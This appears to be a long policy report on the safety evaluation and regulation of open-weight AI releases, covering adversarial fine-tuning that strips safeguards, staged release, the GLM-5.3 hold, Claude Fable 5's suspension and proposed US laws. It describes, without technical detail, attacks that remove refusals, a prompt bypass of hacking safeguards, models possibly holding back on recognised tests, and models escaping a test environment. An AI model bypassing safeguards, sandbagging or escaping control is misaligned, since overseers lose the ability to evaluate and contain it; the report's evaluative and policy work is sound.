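Leading models were already beating experts on written biology tests at the time of the trial, but novices apparently could not turn the models' knowledge into results. For one task the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

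Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A determined attacker might have years of training, better tools or a model fine-tuned for the purpose, and models have improved a lot since 2025. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

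The trial suggests that low scores are more informative than high ones. If a model fails at written questions even after skilled testers have tried to get its best performance, it probably can't help a novice much in the laboratory. A model that does well may or may not help. Wallace and colleagues reason similarly about their simulated networks, where failure was strong evidence that a model lacked the skills for a real attack and success would have proved less. The gap between test performance and real-world capability is probably smaller for hacking, since the model can carry out the attack itself without relying on a person's manual skill.

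Developers can't run a trial like this for every release. This one took eight weeks, two of the companies released new models before it finished, and the results came out six months later. Public bodies could instead run one every year or so to find out what a given score on the written tests means in practice.

### What a reviewer should require

Qi and colleagues suggest learning from the makers of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer knows what the safe survived and does not assume that nobody can open it. A developer who calls a model "tamper-resistant" should have to be as specific about what the model has withstood.

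The studies in this section show how much the attacks can differ:

| Study | Size of model | Strength of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | At most 16 steps on 128 examples | Most of the suppressed knowledge returned |
| Qi and colleagues, on TAR | 8 billion | 1,000 steps, with each attack run five times | Most of the suppressed knowledge returned |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens | The filter held unless the attacker also supplied the information |
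| Wallace and colleagues | 117 billion | An attacker with at least $1 million of computing time | Refusals almost disappeared, and biology scores rose |

A reviewer should first ask for the attack budget, which the developer should declare before testing begins. It should cover the testers' money, time, skill, data, methods and number of attempts, and match the attacker described in the dossier. If that attacker is a criminal group with $1 million, a safeguard's survival of a $200 attack is almost no evidence that it would hold. The number of training steps alone is a poor measure of an attack, because someone who can run 100 steps can usually run several thousand more for very little money.

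Testers need access to the model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes full-access audits as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with filtering the training data. It calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before an open release. Full access is also risky, because a tester who succeeds has made a dangerous model and must keep it secure. OpenAI, for example, did not release its modified versions of gpt-oss.

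At least some of the attackers should be independent of the developer. TAR and RepNoise both looked durable when their creators tested them but failed when others did the testing. This need not involve dishonesty, since people who have spent months on a defence tend to think of the attacks it was built to stop. The developer should not learn the outside team's methods until the test is over, or it may prepare only for those attacks. AISI's secret attack in the study by Che and colleagues is a good model.

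The developer should report what remains uncertain, including how much the results varied between runs and whether the model was still getting more dangerous when testing stopped. It should also report the most successful attack as well as the average. In the gpt-oss study, having many copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve its score on the test of practical biological know-how, so adding more copies would probably not have helped. But its success at hacking challenges kept rising with the number of attempts. A reviewer should leave a wider margin below the danger threshold when scores are still rising, or when the model might have recognised the test and held back.

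Finally, the reviewer should check when the safeguard was last tested. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues published attacks that got past defences, some of them only about a year old. A developer that relies on a safeguard should have someone test it against the newest published attacks shortly before releasing the weights.

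## What can staged release and monitoring still correct?

Tests before release depend partly on guesses about how people will use a model. In a staged release, the developer opens access in steps and can stop at each one, replacing some of these guesses with observation.

OpenAI tried an early form of staged release in 2019. It withheld the full GPT-2 over fears of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). It published smaller versions first and released the full model that November. Each step was irreversible because it put weights online. In newer proposals, the developer gradually widens access to one hosted model and publishes the weights last, if at all.

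### What each stage reveals

| Stage | New evidence | What the developer can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model handles long, real tasks, and how dangerous it is after staff modify it | Whether to retrain the model, add safeguards or abandon it |
| Vetted outside testers | Faults that staff missed, and weaknesses the model finds in defenders' own systems | Whether to let the public in, and how long defenders need first |
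| Monitored public access | What customers do with the model, including attempts at misuse | Whether to patch, restrict or withdraw it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What customers train the model to do, and whether its safeguards survive | Whether to close accounts or stop offering fine-tuning |
| Open weights | Public derivatives and reported incidents | Whether to keep distributing copies |

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by Thinking Machines on 31 July 2026, recommends similar stages. The company had recently released the weights of its first models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The paper argues that early access lets defenders prepare, and cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public.

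Customers who fine-tune a hosted model can make it more dangerous than they could with prompts alone, but the provider can watch for misuse and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it benefits if developers offer hosted fine-tuning before releasing a model's weights. This stage is still useful because it gives a preview of what people might do with the weights.

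Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, but giving them even to approved researchers risks a leak. In 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. A developer can reduce this risk by having researchers work on its own machines.

Frequent misuse during the hosted stages is a strong reason not to publish the weights, but a low rate is only weak reassurance. People with serious plans to misuse the model may avoid a service that records what they type, especially if they expect the weights to come out soon.

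Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, what should pause the process or how to measure whether defenders are ready. For Inkling, it combined its own tests with tests by four outside organisations and a study of versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the weights were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, a baseline that changes as new models are released. A developer should write down the conditions for each step before it sees the results, so that the evidence determines when it proceeds, rather than a timetable.

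### The two-week hold on GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Anyone could subscribe, from $18 a month, but only vetted security partners got the most sensitive features for developing attacks, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

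Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. Mythos 5 remained well ahead at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 78.0% on ExploitBench compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

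For a decision about releasing weights, the more relevant comparison is with models that attackers could already download. Kimi K3, then a leading open-weight model, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, another test of attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks and Kimi K3 completed 36 with the same budget, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release by the IT firm noze. By Z.ai's own figures, the release therefore added a lot to the capabilities attackers could download.

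US and British government testers found in July that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. This suggests that fears about Kimi K3 were exaggerated, but it is little reassurance about a model that scores much higher.

Z.ai published its test scores, and it released details of how it had run the tests along with the weights. It also opened a public ledger of flaws its models had found, with 2,436 entries from 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The company disclosed much less about the two weeks. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But their only source is Z.ai's statement from launch day, before those evaluations took place, and Z.ai co-wrote their framework. Tse and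 colleagues don't report what the security partners found, whether anyone tested a maliciously modified version, or what result would have stopped the release.

Z.ai announced the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the launch, though noze dates them to 25 August. Two weeks is long enough to find an obvious fault or train a model to refuse more requests. In *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, the user GrizzlyBear5678 complained that the published model was too restrictive, but people can remove refusals from weights they hold.

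A full outside evaluation would probably have taken longer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, finished assessing GLM-5.2, the previous model, 22 days after its release. Software makers probably needed more time too. Around the launch, Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the flaws in its ledger and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, according to news.baeke.info (2026), which summarises the company's announcement.

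Keeping flaws secret protects users while software makers prepare fixes, but anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can use it to examine the same software and may find the same flaws. Some fixes may have been ready by 28 August, but the hold had a fixed end date whether or not they were. Z.ai could instead have promised to publish the weights once software makers had fixed the most serious flaws. On the public evidence, the two-week hold could have improved the model's safeguards but was unlikely to change the decision to publish.

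The hold did not cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version whose weights Z.ai published while the full model was still on hold. By 2 September, noze counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model. Other people had already made compressed copies of both.

The delay gave Z.ai commercial advantages, since nobody else could host the full model for two weeks and the warning about the model's hacking ability attracted publicity. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, called the company's finances "completely unsustainable", which suggests it needed the income. But Lea was not discussing the delay, and two weeks of exclusive sales would do little to fix the company's finances.

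The licence points to a longer-term commercial interest. Companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. This could limit misuse through the largest cloud services, but it also gives Z.ai power over its biggest potential competitors and would not stop a criminal group from running its own copy. Critics of the release also had commercial interests. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which sells competing hosted models, warned three days after the launch that open-weight models with such skills would increase the threat from hackers.

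### How Anthropic corrected a hosted model

A similar concern about hacking led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, which led Anthropic to suspend the model.

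Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to an older model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Access returned the next day with the new classifier in place for every user.

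The correction left users without the model for 19 days, and the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back, but it later reported that even much weaker models could reproduce the one attack. If that is right, the government suspended the model over a minor fault, though it could reverse that mistake within weeks.

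### Monitoring after the weights are public

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found that even for hosted systems, companies lack agreed monitoring methods and often don't know what to measure. The study, report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants.

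One workshop participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Rao and colleagues also cite research showing that nobody has a central view of how people use such models. Their study covers only AI systems and the components these interact with directly, and leaves out how models spread. Much of the useful monitoring of open-weight models falls outside that scope.

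Researchers can trace a derivative model to its parent by comparing its weights or behaviour with those of known models. Developers can also hide a signature in the weights before release. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. It expects the harder task to be getting hosting sites to adopt the methods. Tracing could identify the parent model when a derivative's maker doesn't name it, but investigators need access to the derivative. If a criminal keeps it private, investigators may have only its outputs.

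A watermark can be a hidden pattern that identifies text or images as AI-generated. The developer of a hosted model can add one to everything its service produces. But someone who runs open weights can omit the watermark if a separate program adds it, or weaken it by fine-tuning if it is built into the model. Watermarks still help researchers study how AI-generated material spreads, because many users don't bother to remove them. However, material without a watermark may still be AI-generated.

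Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can require people to identify themselves before downloading a model, and can remove dangerous derivatives. Z.ai chose not to require identification for *GLM-5.3*, and its Hugging Face record lists it as open to anyone, with 442,064 downloads. Identity checks would have deterred some casual misusers, but one approved person could still have posted a copy elsewhere. A removed model can also stay available elsewhere, and services such as Pirate Face exist partly for that purpose.

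Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody tested for. Rao and colleagues describe a reporting system with no central body, in which each database uses its own criteria and companies have little incentive to contribute. Attention also tends to follow news coverage, so harm that is small for each person but affects thousands may never appear as an incident.

When a model's weights are open, investigators also have to identify which model was used. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Other governments can take a finding like this as a warning, but developers may not learn from it whether their own models were involved, because an agent is software that can often work with several models.

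Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of hosted models with abilities similar to those of the open-weight model. If customers of a hosted model start asking for help with a new kind of fraud, people with open weights may well be trying it too. This can reveal a type of misuse early but not how common it is, since careful criminals have reason to avoid a monitored service. It also depends on the hosted model's developer sharing what it sees, which privacy law and customer contracts may prevent.

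### When recall is impossible

If a published model proves too dangerous, its developer can still stop offering downloads. The UK AI Security Institute expects this to slow the spread, and suggests publishing a safer replacement so that people abandon the old model sooner. That works best with ordinary users, since attackers can keep the old model. Emergency powers, such as those in some AI bills, have the same limit.

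The remaining option is to protect the people and systems that the model could harm. This starts with a warning that explains what the model can do, which systems are at risk and how to recognise an attack. The developer should send the warning privately to those who can act on it before making it public, since the same details could help attackers. The dossier should name these contacts before release so that the developer can reach them quickly.

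When the danger is hacking, patching is the closest thing to a recall. Once a software maker fixes a flaw and users install the fix, no copy of the model can exploit that flaw on their machines. The model may find other flaws, but defenders can also use it to look for them. Z.ai, for example, offers to use one of its GLM models to scan open-source projects for flaws.

But patches take time to reach users. Security updates in language-model projects had a median delay of 11 days, and at that delay a two-week hold would have been long enough only if every fix had been ready within the first three days. Some old devices will never get a fix, so their owners have to disconnect them or protect them some other way.

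Other harms are harder to defend against. Banks can add checks against a new kind of fraud, though customers may lose money before the checks are in place. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but this doesn't help once somebody has made and released a pathogen. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. A developer whose model might give meaningful help with biological weapons therefore cannot rely on correcting a mistake after release. It needs much stronger evidence before publishing the weights than it would for a model whose main danger is finding software flaws that others can fix.

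## Should governments be able to block a release?

In the European Union and the United States, developers decide for themselves whether their evidence justifies publishing a model's weights. Several American proposals would give the government a larger role in that decision. The weakest would require a report that no official has to approve, and the strictest would forbid developers to release a model unless they had complied with federal requirements. Congress has passed none of them. For open weights, the most important feature of each proposal is whether it would let the government act before anyone can download the model.

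### Reports and assessors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the pending bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's law. Its duties increase with the developer's size, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three tiers, measured over the previous three years.

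| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | A public report on each new model, and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also a public safety framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also a licensed independent assessor |

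Under the bill, a developer must do a new risk assessment when it makes a "substantial modification" to how it offers a model, and the bill lists releasing the weights as an example. A company that had hosted a model for months would therefore need a new report before publishing the weights. The rule is sensible, but as in California, the company could publish the report at the same time as the weights, and no official would have to read it first.

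The assessors would judge whether a company's framework and other precautions are good enough, whereas auditors check only whether the company followed its framework. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors would see unredacted records and send their findings to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not withhold a bad report. An assessor whose approved models turned out to be unacceptably risky could lose its licence, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

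The assessment timetable does not suit open weights. An assessor must report at least every six months, not before each release, so a company could publish weights in February and receive a damning report in June. The department could order an extra assessment at any time, but to do so before a release, it would have to know the release was coming. The assessors would also take a while to start work, because the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor.

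Many open-weight developers would never need an assessor. A company with $40 million in revenue would need neither a framework nor an audit, however capable its model was. It would have to report any risk assessments it had made under its framework, but without a framework it may have none. The department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so it could do nothing about a developer that reached the frontier with much less computing, as DeepSeek nearly did with about a thirtieth of the threshold.

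### Government tests without a veto

OpenAI proposed a stricter check on 2 June 2026 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law. Khan (2026) examines it provision by provision in an analysis of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology. The blueprint would require developers to let CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release. However, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish the evaluation by a deadline.

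A test like this would come early enough for open weights, and the FRONTIER Act does not guarantee that. Officials who found something alarming could warn software makers or try to persuade the developer to wait. The blueprint would also keep developers liable for severe harms, and a developer that had ignored a government warning might find it harder to defend itself in court. But Khan points out that the blueprint states this liability as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable rule. The blueprint also does not define "severe risk", although the duty to test depends on that term.

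Senator Mark Warner's bill, which opponents blocked in the Senate on 29 September 2026, would give the government access to models 45 days before release. That is longer than the 30 days in the current voluntary scheme and three times as long as Z.ai held back GLM-5.3. It would be enough time for many of the tests in a dossier, but not for every software maker to fix the flaws those tests revealed. Access alone would let officials see a danger but not stop the release, which is also CAISI's position under OpenAI's blueprint.

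### Powers to stop a release

Anthropic has proposed both a strong veto and a weak one. Its June 2026 proposal was modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Khan describes it as a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. By October, Anthropic was circulating a much milder, confidential bill in Congress. Under that bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Safety advocates objected that this was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

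For open weights, the two versions differ mainly in whether the developer or the government has to act. If the developer needs a passing result before release, the weights stay private when a test is missing or inconclusive. A missing test helps the developer if the government has to persuade a court, because officials have no test result to show the judge.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in some respects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His November plan for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Blocking a training run would be the earliest of these interventions because it would prevent the weights from existing, but the government would have to rely on predictions because an untrained model cannot be tested. The plan also proposes a wait of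 perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, not before weights are published.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have also discussed a veto, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The burden of going to court would fall on the developer, whereas Anthropic's October draft would put it on the government.

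The senators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said that without agreement between the parties, any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January.

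The strictest bill, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they had complied with a federal evaluation programme. Its strength would depend on what counts as compliance. If developers only had to hand over the model and answer questions, the bill would impose a filing duty with a severe penalty. It would require pre-market approval only if developers also had to get a satisfactory result.

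| Proposal | Routine step before release | Could officials keep weights private? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A report, possibly on the same day | Only by an emergency order issued in time | House bill, July 2026 |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A government test | No | Company proposal, June 2026 |
| Warner's bill | Government access for 45 days | Access alone would not let them | Blocked on 29 September 2026 |
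| Anthropic's bill | Evaluation by unlicensed evaluators | Only if a court agreed that the risk was imminent | Leaked in October 2026 |
| Senate draft | Tests, with the tester in dispute | Yes, unless a court overruled them | Stalled in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's framework | Tests that the model must pass | Yes | Company proposal, June 2026 |
| Amodei's plan | Outside tests and evaluators inside companies | Yes, by blocking the training | Proposal, November 2026 |
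| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compliance with a federal programme | Yes, if the developer had not complied | Senate bill, not passed |

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Why emergency orders come too late

The FRONTIER Act does contain one power to block a release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has two stages:

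1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the developer can ask for a hearing at which the Secretary has to justify it.
2. The Secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order. This lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding each time. The developer can challenge it in court.

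Suppose a company plans to publish weights on 1 March. On 20 February its assessor concludes that the model could help someone build a biological weapon and that the risk is imminent. The assessor has to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, which leaves time for the Secretary to issue an order before the first download. Only the company has the weights at that point, so the order works as well as it would for a hosted model.

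If the assessor instead reaches the same conclusion on 8 March, the Secretary can order the company to delete its download page and stop hosting the model. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. Someone who downloaded the weights on 2 March and has no connection with the company could legally keep using them.

The bill's treatment of derivatives does not change this. An order would normally cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, as well as later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop the company from releasing a slightly altered version under a new name. But it would not bind any additional people, so someone outside the company could still fine-tune the original and post the result.

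A broader law could make it illegal for anyone to keep a copy, but officials would have to find the copies first. Even if only one in a hundred early downloads of GLM-5.3-Flash produced a lasting copy, officials would have to trace more than 4,000 copies, many in other countries.

The penalties may do more good than the orders. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. However, these penalties apply only once an order is in place. A developer that published dangerous weights before anyone noticed would face at most the much smaller penalties for poor reporting.

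The Secretary therefore needs early warning to act in time, and the bill provides some. About every three months, large developers would send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds of incident, including the theft of weights, involve no actual harm. But it also observes that the government could see a lot and still act only on large events.

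The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, so damage above $1 billion counts only if it comes from a single incident. A model that helped criminals steal $1,000 from each of two million people in separate frauds would cause $2 billion in damage without meeting the definition. The definition also covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that an earlier open-weight model already makes the same help public. But a separate clause, also in California's law, does not excuse information that people can get only from another AI model. Unless Congress clarified this, a court might have to decide whether the release of one dangerous model exempts later models that give the same help.

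The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would get written reasons and a way to appeal. This would improve on the government's actions in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 without explaining the danger. The system is a good one for hosted models, because suspending them works and a mistaken suspension can end within weeks.

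Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to remain able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A duty limited to the developer's own servers would do nothing about downloaded copies. Extending it to those copies, which no developer can shut down, would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any covered model, including safe ones. Congress should decide openly whether the duty covers downloaded copies.

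### How a veto changes what developers find out

A veto can be useful even if the regulator rarely refuses a model, because it changes which tests a developer has reason to run. In a hypothetical example, publishing a model is worth $40 million to a company, and a thorough worst-case evaluation costs $5 million. With no veto, the company gets $40 million by publishing at once and at most $35 million by testing first. The test might also produce bad news the company would have to explain. The company will therefore skip the test unless it worries about liability or its reputation.

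If a regulator refuses every model that lacks the test, the company can no longer publish without running it. It can either earn nothing or spend $5 million on the test for a chance to earn $40 million. It will run the test if it thinks the chance of approval is more than one in eight.

This reasoning fits both the trials that drug companies run under the FDA's veto and the incomplete dossiers that chemical companies file under REACH. But the two industries differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the veto explains the gap in evidence.

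Open-weight developers have so far behaved more like the chemical companies, since most skip the kinds of testing that Paskov and colleagues recommend. A rule that only required a report would probably improve reporting more than testing, because a developer could comply by accurately stating that it did little testing.

A veto also gives developers a reason to present their evidence selectively. A company with $40 million at stake may run ten tests and submit only the six most favorable results. The regulator can reduce this problem by agreeing on the tests with the company in advance and having someone else repeat the important ones, but this makes approval slower and more expensive.

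### Delay and weak agencies

Opponents of requiring approval worry first about delay. A regulator gets blamed for approving a harmful model, but few people notice the benefits lost when it holds back a good one. It may therefore keep asking for more evidence. European authorities considered Pioneer's insect-resistant maize for more than a decade without formally refusing it.

OpenAI's blueprint proposes a deadline after which the developer may release the model. That works for hosted models, which the developer can still restrict if the test later reveals a problem. For open weights, a late result would be nearly useless. It would be better to let the developer host the model when the deadline passes but keep the weights private until the regulator either consents or gives its reasons for refusing. The developer could then earn some money, and most users could try the model. People who need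 to run it on their own machines, such as hospitals with confidential records, would still have to wait.

How long a review should be allowed to take depends on how well it can detect harmful models. In the worked example about irreversible choices, a perfect test was worth 60 and a test that caught half of harmful models was worth 30. If each month of delay reduced that value by 5, the perfect test would justify waiting up to 12 months and the weaker one up to six. A regulator whose tests reveal little should therefore have a short deadline.

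A related objection is that the agencies are too weak to judge the evidence. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether a model could escape human control or speed up its own development. A mandatory test binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. An overworked agency with a veto might approve every model it received or delay them all. Its approval could then do harm by falsely assuring the public that someone had properly checked a model.

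The FRONTIER Act deals with this partly by licensing private assessors. It requires them to be independent of the AI industry and calls for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether they are. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group, argues that a private market for assessment doesn't exist yet, so the government must do the work first and gradually hand it over. Khan also suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. Starting with government assessment seems better for open weights, since public testers would not depend on the developers for future work. They would still need money, which fees like those the FDA charges could provide.

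Agencies also need time to prepare before Congress removes existing rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, and from requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The Act would probably also rule out a Massachusetts provision for independent evaluators if it placed duties on developers.

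The ban on state rules has no starting date of its own, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework. For part of that year, developers might not have to publish one under either state or federal law. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working. Khan warns of a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint.

### Capture and open competition

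Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or a few companies in it, shapes regulation to its own advantage. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic and OpenAI sell hosted models, and open-weight models compete with them at much lower prices. A rule that made weights harder to publish would help both companies even if it made nobody safer.

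Such rules can also favour the companies that write them. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. Khan describes the required audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up would meet just as it reached the frontier. Neither the threshold nor who would pay is settled, so we can't yet tell how much these requirements would cost a start-up.

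But a company's motive does not show whether its proposal is right. Amodei's plan would also place burdens on Anthropic, including evaluators inside the company and a government that could stop its training runs. Capture can also make rules weaker. Anthropic's October draft would have made it harder for the government to block a model than its June framework would have, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would prefer the draft. Lawmakers should judge each provision by who would benefit from it, regardless of who proposed it.

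An honest regulator can favour established companies too. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter modelled a regulator that learns about products over time and cares about its reputation. Early and familiar producers can do better in this model without any corruption. A pattern of quick approvals for large companies would therefore not prove that they had captured the regulator, though newcomers would lose business either way.

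The loss of open competition is the most serious of these drawbacks. Suppose a developer would gain only $4 million from publishing a model, because it gives the weights away, but the public would gain $100 million. If the required evaluation costs $5 million, the developer will abandon the model even if it is certain of approval. A large company with a hosted product could easily pay that amount. Over time, people might be left with fewer suppliers, all of which could withdraw their models or raise prices.

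Exempting open weights altogether, as the voluntary federal scheme apparently does, protects competition but gives the least review to the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Two narrower measures would better preserve both competition and review. The government could pay for the evaluation when the developer earns little from the release, and it could require one only for models that reach a set level of dangerous capability, so that most open-weight models would never come before a regulator.

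### Releases from abroad

A national veto would not bind developers in other countries. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if an American regulator blocked a model from Meta, Alibaba or Z.ai could still release a similar one. The veto would then drive users away from American developers and hinder attackers very little. This objection is strong when a comparable foreign model is already available. In that case, the regulator should assess what the additional release would change, as the marginal-risk part of the dossier requires.

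The availability of foreign models is a weaker argument against a veto when a comparable foreign model is expected but not yet released. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match the hacking ability of closed ones. A veto that kept an unusually capable American model private for that long would give software makers time to fix flaws, even if a Chinese developer eventually published something as good. The veto would have to end once it no longer achieved anything, and a regulator may be slow to admit that it should.

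Governments could also agree to apply the same rule. In a statement on 30 November 2026 titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

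A British veto would stop few releases, because most developers of leading open-weight models are in China and the United States, and people in Britain could still download the weights from elsewhere. But an international agreement on principles would not by itself require developers to submit anything before publishing, and if every government waits for the others, developers will go on making release decisions alone. Britain could meanwhile require evidence from developers based there and offer other countries the testing methods of its AI Security Institute, which has already evaluated open-weight models from China.

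## Where do these requirements fail for general-purpose models?

Approval before release works for medicines partly because they meet conditions that AI models may not. Carpenter and Ezell drew a list of these conditions from the history of the FDA. A regulator must be able to identify the product and the companies responsible for it, measure harm with known methods, check whether companies ran their tests, and stop those that skip them. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell judged that the most capable AI models met these conditions poorly, but they did not claim that this would always be so.

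### When does a changed model need a new dossier?

The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because everyone who takes a drug takes the same molecule. But people fine-tune and compress AI models, and connect them to tools such as a web browser or a program that lets the model work alone for hours. We may therefore learn little about one version from an incident with another. Tools can also make a model more dangerous without changing its weights, so a reviewer who only checks the file's hash will miss the added danger.

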